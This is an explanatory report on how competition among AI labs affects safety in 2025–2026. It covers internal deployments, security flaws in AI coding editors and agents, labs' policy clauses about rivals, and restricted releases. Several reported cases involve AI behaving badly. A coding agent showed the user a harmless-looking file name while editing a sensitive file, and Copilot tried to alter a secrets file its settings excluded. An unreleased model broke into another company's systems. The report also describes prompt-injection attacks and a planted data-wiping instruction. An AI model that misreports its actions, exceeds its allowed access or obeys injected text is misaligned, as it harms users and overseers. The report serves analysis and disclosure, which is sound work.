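The public launch is also a late point to test a model. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said on X that a capable model with bad aims would already do harm during training or the lab's internal tests, Axios reported. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI said in *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) that models used inside labs "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". He also suspected that the tests labs publish don't reflect how they use the models internally.

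Brinton estimated in *If it's not safe for the public* that Anthropic's internal models were, on average, about 5 points ahead of its public ones on Anthropic's index of benchmark results between late February and late September 2026. That gap is roughly twice the difference between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's staff were therefore regularly using models well ahead of any the company sold.

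Competition for a place in code editors gives labs little reason to skip tests before internal use, because customers don't have the model yet. Labs are more tempted to skip these tests to speed up their own research. The alignment evaluation that OpenAI introduced with Astra and its monitoring of the model's full reasoning both apply at this stage.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes replacing each lab's judgement with a fixed wait. A lab would file a digital fingerprint of the model's weights with an auditor, then use the model only for safety testing for a set number of days. The wait would initially be 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems, such as those involving memory or large groups of agents, are hard to find quickly. If the law set a minimum wait for every lab, none could get ahead by testing for less time.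 But the wait would begin when the lab filed the fingerprint, so a lab that filed early versions during training could still launch soon after training ended, provided the final version had completed its own wait.

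## Security flaws in AI coding tools

Labs test their models before release, but developers use those models inside editors and agents, which have their own security flaws. Researchers have found serious ones in most of the leading AI coding tools. One was found the day after launch, and others had been public for months before the affected product was released. Some of these flaws may be due to haste, though there are other explanations, and no vendor is known to have knowingly shipped a flaw to keep up with a rival.

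### Why a coding agent is exposed

Prompt injection works because a language model receives both its instructions and the material it is working on as text, and can't reliably tell them apart. Hidden text that takes over a coding agent is especially dangerous because the agent can edit files and run commands with the developer's permissions. The developer's computer often also holds passwords and keys to a company's cloud accounts.

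Vendors add safeguards around the model. The editor may prompt the user to confirm that they trust a project, the agent may require approval before a risky step, and a sandbox may limit what the agent's commands can reach. These safeguards interrupt people or restrict the agent, so a vendor competing on convenience has a reason to loosen them.

A model's own caution can't replace safeguards in the editor. A model that does well in its lab's tests can still be unsafe in a badly designed editor. *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, a post on the security blog Embrace the Red, reports that both Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could be made to run a hostile script of a kind that many models refuse.

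*Impossible to hide secret* (Akhond, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2026) found, from 446 Reddit posts, that most of the problems developers notice come from the tool's design, such as what data it can reach and what it can do unchecked. In one case that the researchers reproduced, Copilot read a file of secrets and tried to change it, although the settings were meant to keep it out. Testing the model alone for another month would probably miss problems like this.

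### IDEsaster and its successors

The security researcher Ari Marzouk spent six months looking for flaws in AI code editors and extensions. He called the results "IDEsaster", after IDE (integrated development environment). The Hacker News (2025) reported in December that he had found more than 30 flaws, 24 of which had a CVE identifier, an entry in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The affected products included Cursor, Windsurf, GitHub Copilot, Kiro, Zed, Roo Code, Junie and Cline. The attacks combined prompt injection with legitimate editor features, and several worked on every tool he tested.

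*Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026) describes a project that published over two dozen flaws in coding agents during August 2025. Some vendors fixed them quickly, while others were slow or did nothing. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, responded in October with *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025). AWS acknowledged that some commands could run without the user's confirmation, and also pointed out that the user first had to open a chat and deliberately access a malicious file.

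Two studies in 2026 each looked for one type of weakness across several tools. *GhostApproval*, by the cloud-security company Wiz, tested whether a project could mislead an agent about which file it was changing. Forever Security examined the browsers that coding tools now include, as Zorz (2026) reported in October in *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex*.

| Study | Tools found vulnerable | Vendors' responses |
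|---|---|---|
| IDEsaster, December 2025 | All those tested, including the eight above | 24 flaws with CVE identifiers |
| GhostApproval, July 2026 | 6 of 6 | Three fixes, two acknowledgements without a fix, one rejection |
| Forever Security, October 2026 | 5 of 5 | Cursor and Copilot fixed; Codex and VS Code unfixed on 29 October; Anthropic declined Forever's report but accepted another firm's |

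These counts don't show whether the tools are getting safer. Marzouk counted individual flaws, while the later studies counted vulnerable tools, and researchers have little reason to publish a study that finds none. It is also harder to blame haste when every tool failed, because there is no carefully built tool that passed to compare them with. The whole industry may have hurried, or everyone may have overlooked the same problems.

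The GhostApproval flaw is better evidence of haste than most flaws, because programmers have known about this type of weakness for decades, so the novelty of AI agents is a poor excuse. Wiz described the tools as "shipping rapidly to capture a hot market", but it inferred this from the market and the flaws, without access to any company's release schedule.

Underhill (2026), in *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents*, reported that the security firm Novee had found critical flaws in those labs' agents, running with default settings in the labs' own code repositories. These flaws seem more likely to have been oversights, because a lab in a hurry might knowingly put its customers at risk but is less likely to knowingly expose its own code.

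Vendors also disagree with researchers about what counts as a flaw. Anthropic rejected the GhostApproval report because the user had already trusted the folder and approved the edit. Wiz replied that the approval meant little, since Claude Code had identified the sensitive file in its reasoning but showed the user only a harmless-looking name. Anthropic later said it had added a warning in version 2.1.32, nine days before the report. But Wiz lists version 2.1.42 as affected, and Forkast says the patch came in version 2.1.64.

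A vendor may fix a flaw without acknowledging it as one. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust* that in 2026 Cursor fixed a flaw that let a project run commands before the user had trusted it, then closed the report as "informative". Counts of officially recognised flaws therefore depend partly on how vendors label them.

### Antigravity: a flaw within a day

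Google launched its code editor Antigravity on 18 November 2025, alongside the model Gemini 3 Pro. The next day, the security company Mindgard found that a malicious project could leave behind code that ran whenever Antigravity started, even after the user reinstalled the editor. The strictest settings didn't prevent this, according to Mindgard's *Forced Descent* (2025).

Google closed Mindgard's report on 21 November, saying it already knew about the issue, and reopened it the same day after Mindgard objected. On 25 November, Google passed the report to the product team to decide whether the flaw needed fixing.

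Google evidently knew about the general danger. Antigravity's trust prompt warned that the agent might take unsafe actions that led to stolen or lost data. Willison (2025) noted in *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* that by 25 November, Google also had a public page listing data theft and hostile command execution as known issues it was working to fix. Embrace the Red wrote that Google began this page only after researchers started reporting flaws.

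Some of the flaws were also old. Google had built Antigravity partly from Windsurf's code, which it licensed for about $2.4 billion. The blog Embrace the Red had reported flaws to Windsurf in May 2025, and six months later it found that Antigravity could still leak data in the same ways. The blog had also published write-ups in August, so Google could have known about the flaws even if Windsurf never passed on the reports. The blog considered the fixes relatively simple.

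Of these cases, this one comes closest to a vendor shipping a flaw it knew about. Embrace the Red didn't know why the flaws were still there, but guessed that the launch had caught Google's security team "a bit off guard". If so, the product probably went out without a full security review. OpenAI and Anthropic also released coding models that month, which gave Google a reason to hurry, but there is no evidence that it moved the launch because of them.

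Google seems to have decided that some of the risks were acceptable. It initially labelled Mindgard's finding "intended behaviour", and it declined to treat two later findings in *The Space Race* (Magid and Kupchik, 2026) as security problems. It did fix a third, a leak of users' login tokens over the network, in January 2026. If Google had only run out of time before launch, it would probably have accepted the reports and fixed the flaws later.

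### Amazon Q: a tampered update

In July 2025, a hacker got malicious instructions into an official update of Amazon Q, an AI coding extension for VS Code. The instructions told the AI agent to wipe data. The hacker reported submitting the change on 13 July, and Amazon released it in version 1.84.0 on 17 July, according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025). Developers had installed the extension more than 964,000 times.

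The tampered version was available for six days before security researchers alerted Amazon on 23 July. Amazon released a clean version the next day, according to mbgsec's *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands* (2025). Only a syntax error prevented the malicious code from running.

AWS first announced that someone had attempted an unapproved change and that no users were affected. Two days later, it updated its *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) to say that the extension had been released with the malicious code. The attacker had used an access token with too many permissions, and an automated process had included the code in the release.

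Automatic releases save time, and a person checking each one might have caught the change. But many software companies automate their releases, whether or not they have close rivals, and this was a routine update to an existing product. According to BeyondMachines, Amazon said the attacker had exploited "a known issue" in two code repositories. It is unclear whether Amazon knew about the issue before the attack. If it did, that would be evidence of negligence, but it wouldn't show that competition was the cause.

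### How long repairs take

The time from report to repair ranges from a day to more than three months:

| Tool and flaw | Reported | Fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q, tampered update | 23 July 2025 | 24 July 2025 | 1 |
| Antigravity, found by Pillar Security | 6 January 2026 | 28 February 2026 | 53 |
| Augment, GhostApproval | 12 February 2026 | Unfixed on 8 July | At least 146 |
| Antigravity, GhostApproval | 26 February 2026 | 22 May 2026 | 85 |
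| Cursor, GhostApproval | 27 February 2026 | 5 June 2026 | 98 |
| Windsurf, GhostApproval | 2 March 2026 | Unfixed on 8 July | At least 128 |
| Amazon Q, GhostApproval | 5 March 2026 | 27 May 2026 | 83 |
| Amazon Q, commands run from project files | 20 April 2026 | 12 May 2026 | 22 |
| Codex, built-in browser | 27 July 2026 | Unfixed on 29 October | At least 94 |

The dates for Pillar's flaw come from CyberScoop, and those for the second Amazon Q flaw of 2026 come from SC Media. The time a vendor takes depends heavily on the flaw. Cursor took 98 days over GhostApproval but three days over the flaw it labelled informative.

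Some of these flaws may be hard to repair. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) tested 20 combinations of AI agents and models on repairing security flaws. Flaws that attackers exploit through a language model's actions were consistently harder and more expensive to repair than other flaws in AI-related software. They may also be harder for human engineers to repair.

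Google, Amazon and Cursor all fixed GhostApproval within two weeks of each other. This fits Arora and colleagues' finding that vendors patch faster when a rival has the same flaw. But Wiz had told all three about the flaw within a week, so similar repair times would produce the same cluster even if competition had no effect.

More researchers are also looking for flaws, with better tools. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI's role in security research, reports that the number of disclosed vulnerabilities across all software more than doubled in 2026, while the time from report to fix hardly changed. A growing list of flaws in coding tools therefore doesn't show that vendors have become more careless. Akhond and colleagues found that complaints on Reddit peaked in mid-2025, then fell and stayed fairly steady until March 2026. This is weak evidence against the idea that the race is making the tools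 steadily worse, although users rarely notice a flaw until someone exploits it.

### Comparison with an older editor

Cursor and Windsurf are modified copies of Microsoft's VS Code, and all three contain Chromium, the software behind Google's Chrome browser. In 2025, OX Security found that VS Code's Chromium was up to date, but Cursor and Windsurf were using a version six major releases old, with at least 80 known flaws. BeyondMachines reported a later count of at least 94 flaws.

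OX Security cautioned that a browser flaw might not be exploitable in a desktop program, so there were probably fewer real dangers than flaws. Running old components is a familiar maintenance problem that the novelty of AI agents doesn't explain. Cursor and Windsurf may have put new features ahead of maintenance because they were competing for users.

However, Microsoft was competing for the same developers with Copilot and still kept VS Code up to date. It had more engineers and didn't have to adapt another company's editor whenever that editor changed. Cursor and Windsurf were also start-ups at the time, not frontier labs. They maintained their editors less well than Microsoft did, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from competition rather than from company size or building on a copy of VS Code.

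VS Code also acquired a new flaw when Microsoft added features for AI. Forever Security found that the editor's built-in browser could let a malicious project read files elsewhere on the computer. All five vendors in that study had relaxed ordinary browser protections so that the AI could preview a project or read a page. Microsoft made this mistake despite years of experience with secure editors, which supports the view that such products are hard to secure.

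Microsoft and Anthropic both declined Forever's reports, saying the user had agreed to trust the project. That defence is weaker for an AI tool than for an ordinary editor. In standard VS Code, a developer can refuse to trust a project and still do a fair amount of work, but Mindgard found that Antigravity's agent wouldn't start without that trust. Forever's Gal Weizman told Zorz that "everyone just hits 'Trust'" because an AI tool is unusable otherwise.

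Competition may therefore affect security more through a tool's design than its launch date, because a vendor could delay a launch by a month and still be tempted to make its agent too trusting.

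## What labs' policies and staff say about competitors

Some labs' safety policies mention competitors. OpenAI's policy lets it loosen its safeguard requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model with weaker safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a broad promise to pause, partly because other labs might not pause too. Executives and staff have said that competition makes it hard for any one lab to slow down. This is evidence that labs feel competitive pressure on safety, although a policy shows only what a lab allows itself to do.

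### OpenAI's terms for weakening safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers dangerous capabilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. If a model reaches the "High" level in any of them, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development.

In April 2025, days after the reports that it had shortened its testing, OpenAI published a second version with a new section on "marginal risk", the risk that a model adds to what already exists. The section deals with a rival that develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI could then adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, but only if it meets these conditions:

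- It rigorously confirms that the rival has done this.
- It judges that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI reasons that a rival's poorly guarded model raises the risk to everyone, which limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. According to Fortune (2025), critics focused on a one-line version of the clause, in which OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements. That line omits the conditions, which make the clause much narrower.

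Whether the clause applies depends on a rival's safeguards, not its launch date. If Google released a better coding model tomorrow with strong safeguards, the clause would not let OpenAI weaken its own. OpenAI would also still have to run its capability tests, which the framework requires for every frontier model before release. Using the clause could still bring a launch forward, because OpenAI would need fewer safeguards, which take time to build and check.

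A rival's weak safeguards can also influence OpenAI in a less visible way. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that recommends whether a model is safe enough to release, considers other companies' models and safeguards in its ordinary reviews, and the four conditions don't apply to those reviews. But OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, so some sign of this influence might appear in a system card.

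The April 2025 clause still seems to be in force. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). By then, it suspected that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and another of its unreleased models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face's systems. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still applied the existing framework. Four weeks later, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said OpenAI was "working on a framework" for its new training practices. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists no new version of the existing framework between 7 October and 9 November.

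OpenAI had expected, but not promised, to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. Astra reached that level before the update, which suggests that OpenAI's models were improving faster than the company was updating its rules for them.

OpenAI has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European law and which has no clause about rivals. If a model's remaining risk is above acceptable levels, OpenAI must add safeguards before releasing it. If OpenAI weakened safeguards under the first framework, it would therefore still have to satisfy the second, although it decides for itself what level of risk is acceptable.

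### Anthropic before and after February 2026

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (September 2023) committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. That commitment always had an exception for what other developers might do. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) traces how the exception grew.

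At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. From October 2024, it could lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Unlike OpenAI, it didn't promise to stay safer than the rival.

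In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this arrangement with two lists. One sets out what it plans to do regardless of its competitors, and the other sets out what it thinks the whole industry should do. It wrote that it couldn't commit to following the second list unilaterally. Semafor's description of this as dropping the pledge to pause is broadly right, but under the old policy a single careless competitor could already have released Anthropic from the pledge.

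Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change: it often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone. As an example of the last problem, it cited a security standard from the research organisation RAND for stopping the most capable state hackers, which RAND considers "currently not possible" to meet.

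Anthropic argued in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. An Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported.

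This is unusually direct evidence that rivals affected a lab's safety commitments. But Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it changed the policy in anticipation. Two of its three published reasons, the ambiguous tests and the political climate, would still apply if it had no commercial rivals. It may be easier for a company to blame competitors than to admit that it doesn't want to pause. The change mainly affected safeguards for future models, since Anthropic still commits to maintaining or improving its existing protection against chemical and biological weapons.

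The new policy includes some promises that depend on competitors. The first two in this table apply to "highly capable" models, which could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or which help to double the rate of AI progress:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
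| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that it is safe | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The table has no row for a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, although close races are the most dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Anthropic wrote that it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations the table doesn't cover, but it didn't promise to.

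These promises could still encourage caution. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm may slow down if it expects its rival to do the same, and a public promise to match careful competitors makes that expectation more reasonable. But the second promise applies only if every relevant competitor is careful.

Anthropic also has to justify any decision to proceed that rests on its competitors' behaviour. If the industry's overall risk is high and Anthropic argues that its own models add little to it, the company must publish a comparison with rivals, explain the benefits of continuing and describe what it has done to promote regulation. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether to proceed, but when this argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve.

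That officer also reviews major contracts, including deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. The officer could therefore object to a distribution deal with a code editor before Anthropic signed it.

Anthropic made two other changes that loosened the link between safety assessments and launches. In October 2024, it extended the interval between comprehensive assessments from three months to six. It had found that the shorter interval forced staff to run frequent evaluations when they could have been testing more thoroughly and improving their methods. Since February 2026, it has also published Risk Reports, its fullest safety assessments, every three to six months instead of with each model. A significantly more capable model needs its own risk analysis when it becomes public, but the smaller releases that fill Copilot's menu don't have to wait for a Risk Report. This gives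 staff more time for difficult work, but each new model gets a less complete assessment.

### Google DeepMind and other developers

From February to September 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also had a broad exception based on competitors' actions. It said the company's adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Williams and colleagues found that the 2024 version didn't mention competitors' safeguards.

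The September version kept a narrower exception for security against theft. It lets Google DeepMind lower the recommended security level if a model's capabilities aren't meaningfully different from those of publicly available models with weaker security. This is easier to defend than an exception for filters, at least when the other model's weights are free to download, because a thief would gain little by stealing similar weights. Google DeepMind also wrote that some safeguards protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. The passages that Williams and colleagues quote contain no equivalent of OpenAI's rule about staying safer than the rival.

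At least six of the thirteen organisations with published frameworks in October 2025 considered competitors' models when judging risk, explicitly or by implication. Besides these three labs, they were Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Meta counted a model as a critical risk only if a threat "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this means two equally dangerous models could both fall outside the category, because either could enable the threat without the other.

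METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that nine of twelve developers' policies that December included conditions for halting deployment, and eight included conditions for halting development.

### How these clauses could lower standards

Suppose four labs have filters that block 99%, 98%, 97% and 95% of dangerous requests, and the fourth loosens its filter to 80%. If the other three have clauses like OpenAI's, and each decides that the extra risk is small, they can all loosen theirs to just above 80%. Williams and colleagues at GovAI call this a "race to the bottom", in which the least responsible company sets the standard.

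OpenAI's promise to stay safer than its rival would keep safety from falling further. Anthropic's old clause had no such promise, so a lab following it might go down to 75%, which would give the others a reason to go even lower.

The promise works only if labs measure each other's safeguards correctly, which is difficult because companies keep some of them secret. Suppose the fourth lab's filter blocks 90% of dangerous requests, but a competitor estimates 80%. The competitor lowers its own filter to 85% and believes it is still safer. The fourth lab can now correctly point to a weaker rival and lower its filter to 86%. Another underestimate would start the process again. Williams and colleagues note that labs struggle to assess even their own models, and that commercial pressure could bias their judgement of competitors' safeguards.

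Standards could also slip gradually. If each decision raises total risk by 2%, a lab might call each one insignificant, yet ten such decisions would raise it by about 22%. OpenAI's framework requires that each change, taken separately, not meaningfully increase risk, but it sets no limit on the combined increase.

When a lab publicly acknowledges that it has weakened its safeguards, outsiders can object more easily, but other labs could also weaken theirs. The announcement gives competitors much of the confirmation they need to use the similar clauses in their own policies.

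The argument for these clauses is strongest for deliberate misuse. A criminal refused by one model may use another, so a stricter filter might achieve little. Williams and colleagues point out that this assumes criminals know about the model with the weaker filter, can switch to it easily and gain nothing by combining the two. They consider the first two assumptions questionable and the third unlikely.

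A code editor with a model picker makes the second assumption more plausible. But it also makes the third less plausible, because a user can split a task between models. Easy switching therefore doesn't clearly justify weaker filters.

The argument is weaker still for accidents, such as bad health advice, because the harm grows with the number of people using a poorly guarded model. It is weakest for the risk that an AI system escapes human control, because the existence of one model doesn't make another safer. If one model has a 1% chance of causing such a disaster, a second model with the same independent risk raises the total to 1.99%.

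Labs have some reasons not to use these clauses. A company that recognises a danger, installs a safeguard and later weakens it will struggle to convince a court that the harm was unforeseeable. Customers may also pay more for products from a company with a good safety record. Williams and colleagues warn that incentives could lead labs to lower their standards this way, but they give no example of a lab invoking such a clause.

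### The July 2026 safety index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI, grades companies' safety practices in its AI Safety Index. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. They relied mostly on public policies, research, news reports and company disclosures, along with a survey that five of the companies completed.

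Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. Meta rose from sixth to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. The industry scored lowest on existential safety, which includes preventing a highly capable system from escaping human control.

The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or removed earlier commitments to pause if their systems reached specified danger thresholds. They called this "moving the goalposts". Anyone can confirm Anthropic's change by comparing its earlier and later policies.

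The grades depend much more on judgement. The institute has long called for strong action on AI, and its panel included prominent researchers who share its concerns, such as Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, said AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". Reviewers with different views might have graded the same documents more generously. None of the three failing companies answered the survey, so they may have missed out on credit for unpublished work.

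Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights. It argued that businesses using its models can add the safety controls they need, and that open models let outsiders check a technology that a few companies would otherwise control. This is a fair complaint about any indicator that rewards central control, but it is less convincing for the most dangerous capabilities, because a criminal who has the weights can leave out the safety controls.

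The following month, OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach and early evidence that Astra might be at the Critical level. Fortune (2026) reported that an internal policy document had committed the company to a pause at that level, and that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety concerns. This complicates the finding about pauses, because a weakened commitment can still affect what a lab does.

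The index shows that written commitments became weaker while competition was intense, but during the same period labs also learned more about their models, found some early rules unworkable and faced new laws. Separating these causes would require records of each company's discussions about revising its policy.

### Employees who want everyone to slow down

In July 2026, employees of the leading labs began signing "Pacing the Frontier", a statement urging the US government to back an international framework that could slow AI development. More than 1,200 signed, including people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. They wrote that no lab could risk slowing down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Leo Gao of OpenAI added, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

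The signatories work at the companies and know more than outsiders about how their employers make decisions. But their signatures are weak evidence of how common the view is among staff who didn't sign. Researchers could get better evidence by asking a random sample of staff whether a competitor's launch had ever shortened a safety test they worked on.

The statement was also close to the official position of the signatories' employers, so employees risked little by signing it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company had helped shape the statement's wording and that pacing development was "in everyone's interest". On 4 June, Anthropic had already called for a globally coordinated way to pause.

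A lab could take that position for two different reasons. It may want to be careful but fear that its competitors won't be, as in Askell and colleagues' model, or it may be using competitors as an excuse not to slow down. Both kinds of lab would ask for a rule that binds everyone. They would behave differently when slowing down was possible but meant a sacrifice, so a lab's actions are better evidence of its motive than its statements.

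The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company can slow development without help from regulators, Semafor reported. OpenAI's two-week pause shows that one can, at least for short periods. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", which a competitor might avoid. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, used the occasion to call for tools to coordinate pacing across labs and countries, according to Fortune.

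OpenAI has since proposed, in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, combining collective action by labs with government measures that change their incentives. But Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also wrote in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps to prevent a concentration of power. A lab can hold this view and still want common safety rules.

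### People who left, and pressure from investors

Former employees can speak more freely than current ones, but they are unrepresentative. People who think their employer is behaving recklessly are more likely to leave, and journalists are more likely to interview former employees who raise concerns. Former employees' accounts are most useful when they describe specific events that others can check.

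Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns and now runs the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose worked example Gan used. He told Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, that he didn't believe AI could be scaled up safely. AI company employees have since invited him to give talks, and he described a "continuous process of conflicted feelings" inside the companies about whether to stop. His account is believable for the people who invited him, but they were probably more worried than their colleagues. He didn't name a test that a lab cut because of a competitor.

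Others disagree with him about the danger. President Trump has said he won't slow AI down and argues that companies already face civil or criminal liability if their products aren't safe. Akshay Krishnaswamy, chief architect at the software company Palantir, told Mills that people can work out how to scale the models safely.

Much of the pressure that Mills describes comes from investors. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations in the trillions of dollars, and needed a series of better models to justify those valuations. Goldman Sachs expected the industry to spend more than $7 trillion over five years on expanding AI. A lab under this pressure from investors would have reason to hurry even if no code editor offered a choice of models.

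The labs also have to keep customers from moving to cheaper models with downloadable weights. Editors could matter more here, because developers can switch more easily when a cheaper model is in the same menu. A lab may therefore feel that it must always offer something better. But neither Mills nor the employees whom Axios quoted identified a release that a lab brought forward to keep its place in an editor.

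## Releases that were delayed or limited

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both kept powerful models from most of their customers for a time, and OpenAI also stopped some of its training. A lab that cared only about beating its rivals would sell each model as soon as it worked, so when a lab chooses to wait, something besides competition must also be affecting its schedule. A delay imposed by a government doesn't show what the lab's own priorities are, though it may still help a rival.

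### Mythos for approved organisations

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model had learned on its own to exploit hidden security flaws. Axios reported that some of the flaws had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Anthropic decided against a public release because of the cyber risks and shared the model with selected partners. In June, the US government asked an American lab to restrict a model before launch for the first time, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), so Anthropic's earlier decision seems to have been its own.

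The following week, OpenAI released a cybersecurity model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, also only to vetted users, though it could have tried to win customers with an open release while Anthropic held back. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) describes a demonstration for about 50 federal cyber specialists, whose agencies faced the same vetting as companies. Even with restricted access, the two labs were probably still competing for some of the same approved customers.

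Anthropic released a public version, Fable 5, on 9 June, nine weeks after the April announcement. A frontier programming model on OpenRouter loses about half its share in that time, so the delay could have lost Anthropic substantial business. The loss was probably smaller, because some customers already had the preview and Anthropic could keep improving the model.

Safety may not have been the only motive for such restraint. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, listed other explanations for the labs' caution that summer. The labs might have wanted to control their spending before selling shares to the public, or they might have run out of computing power. A lab that lacks the chips to serve an expensive model loses little by limiting who can use it.

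Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone but limited its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, to partners in a programme called Glasswing, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). A lab loses much less by splitting a release this way than by delaying it, because most developers never need the withheld abilities.

### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

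Public access lasted three days. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order barring all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived, including its own employees. Anthropic switched the models off for every customer to be sure of complying, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the government's use of its export control powers as an escalation. In its client guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the firm tells companies to consider whether they need a way to check users' nationality. Anthropic presumably had no quick way to check this for all its customers.

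The order cited national security without giving details. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that the method had exposed a few minor, known flaws. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

Anthropic also defended its testing, saying that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private firms and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch. None had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic argued that withdrawing a model over a narrow jailbreak would stop essentially all new frontier releases if the same standard applied to every lab. It still supported giving the government power to block unsafe models through a transparent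 legal process.

This account comes from Anthropic, which has a product to defend, and the government hasn't published its evidence. But if the account is right, the order removed Anthropic's model while a rival's model with the relevant ability stayed on sale. A restriction like that shifts customers between labs without making the market much safer.

Anthropic gave no figure for lost sales. Its other models remained available, so many customers could switch to those instead of leaving. Anthropic wrote in its statement that its 30-day data retention rule "carries real costs for us with customers", and that many users had complained about its filters. It had therefore accepted some commercial cost for safety before the government intervened.

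### GPT-5.6 and the government's request

Twelve days after the order, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners, The Information reported. The White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices had asked for the limit while the administration worked out how to test new models, according to Axios. On 26 June, OpenAI gave around 20 companies access to three versions of the model (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). Altman wrote in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026).

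Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called its decision voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. OpenAI could legally have refused, but the government had just forced its main rival's best models off the market. Altman told staff that a limited preview was the best way to reach a wide release as soon as possible. On that reasoning, OpenAI accepted a short delay to avoid a longer one.

OpenAI also objected to the arrangement. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the company promised a public release within weeks and wrote that government control of access shouldn't become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from developers and cyber defenders. It is unknown how many customers OpenAI lost because of the preview.

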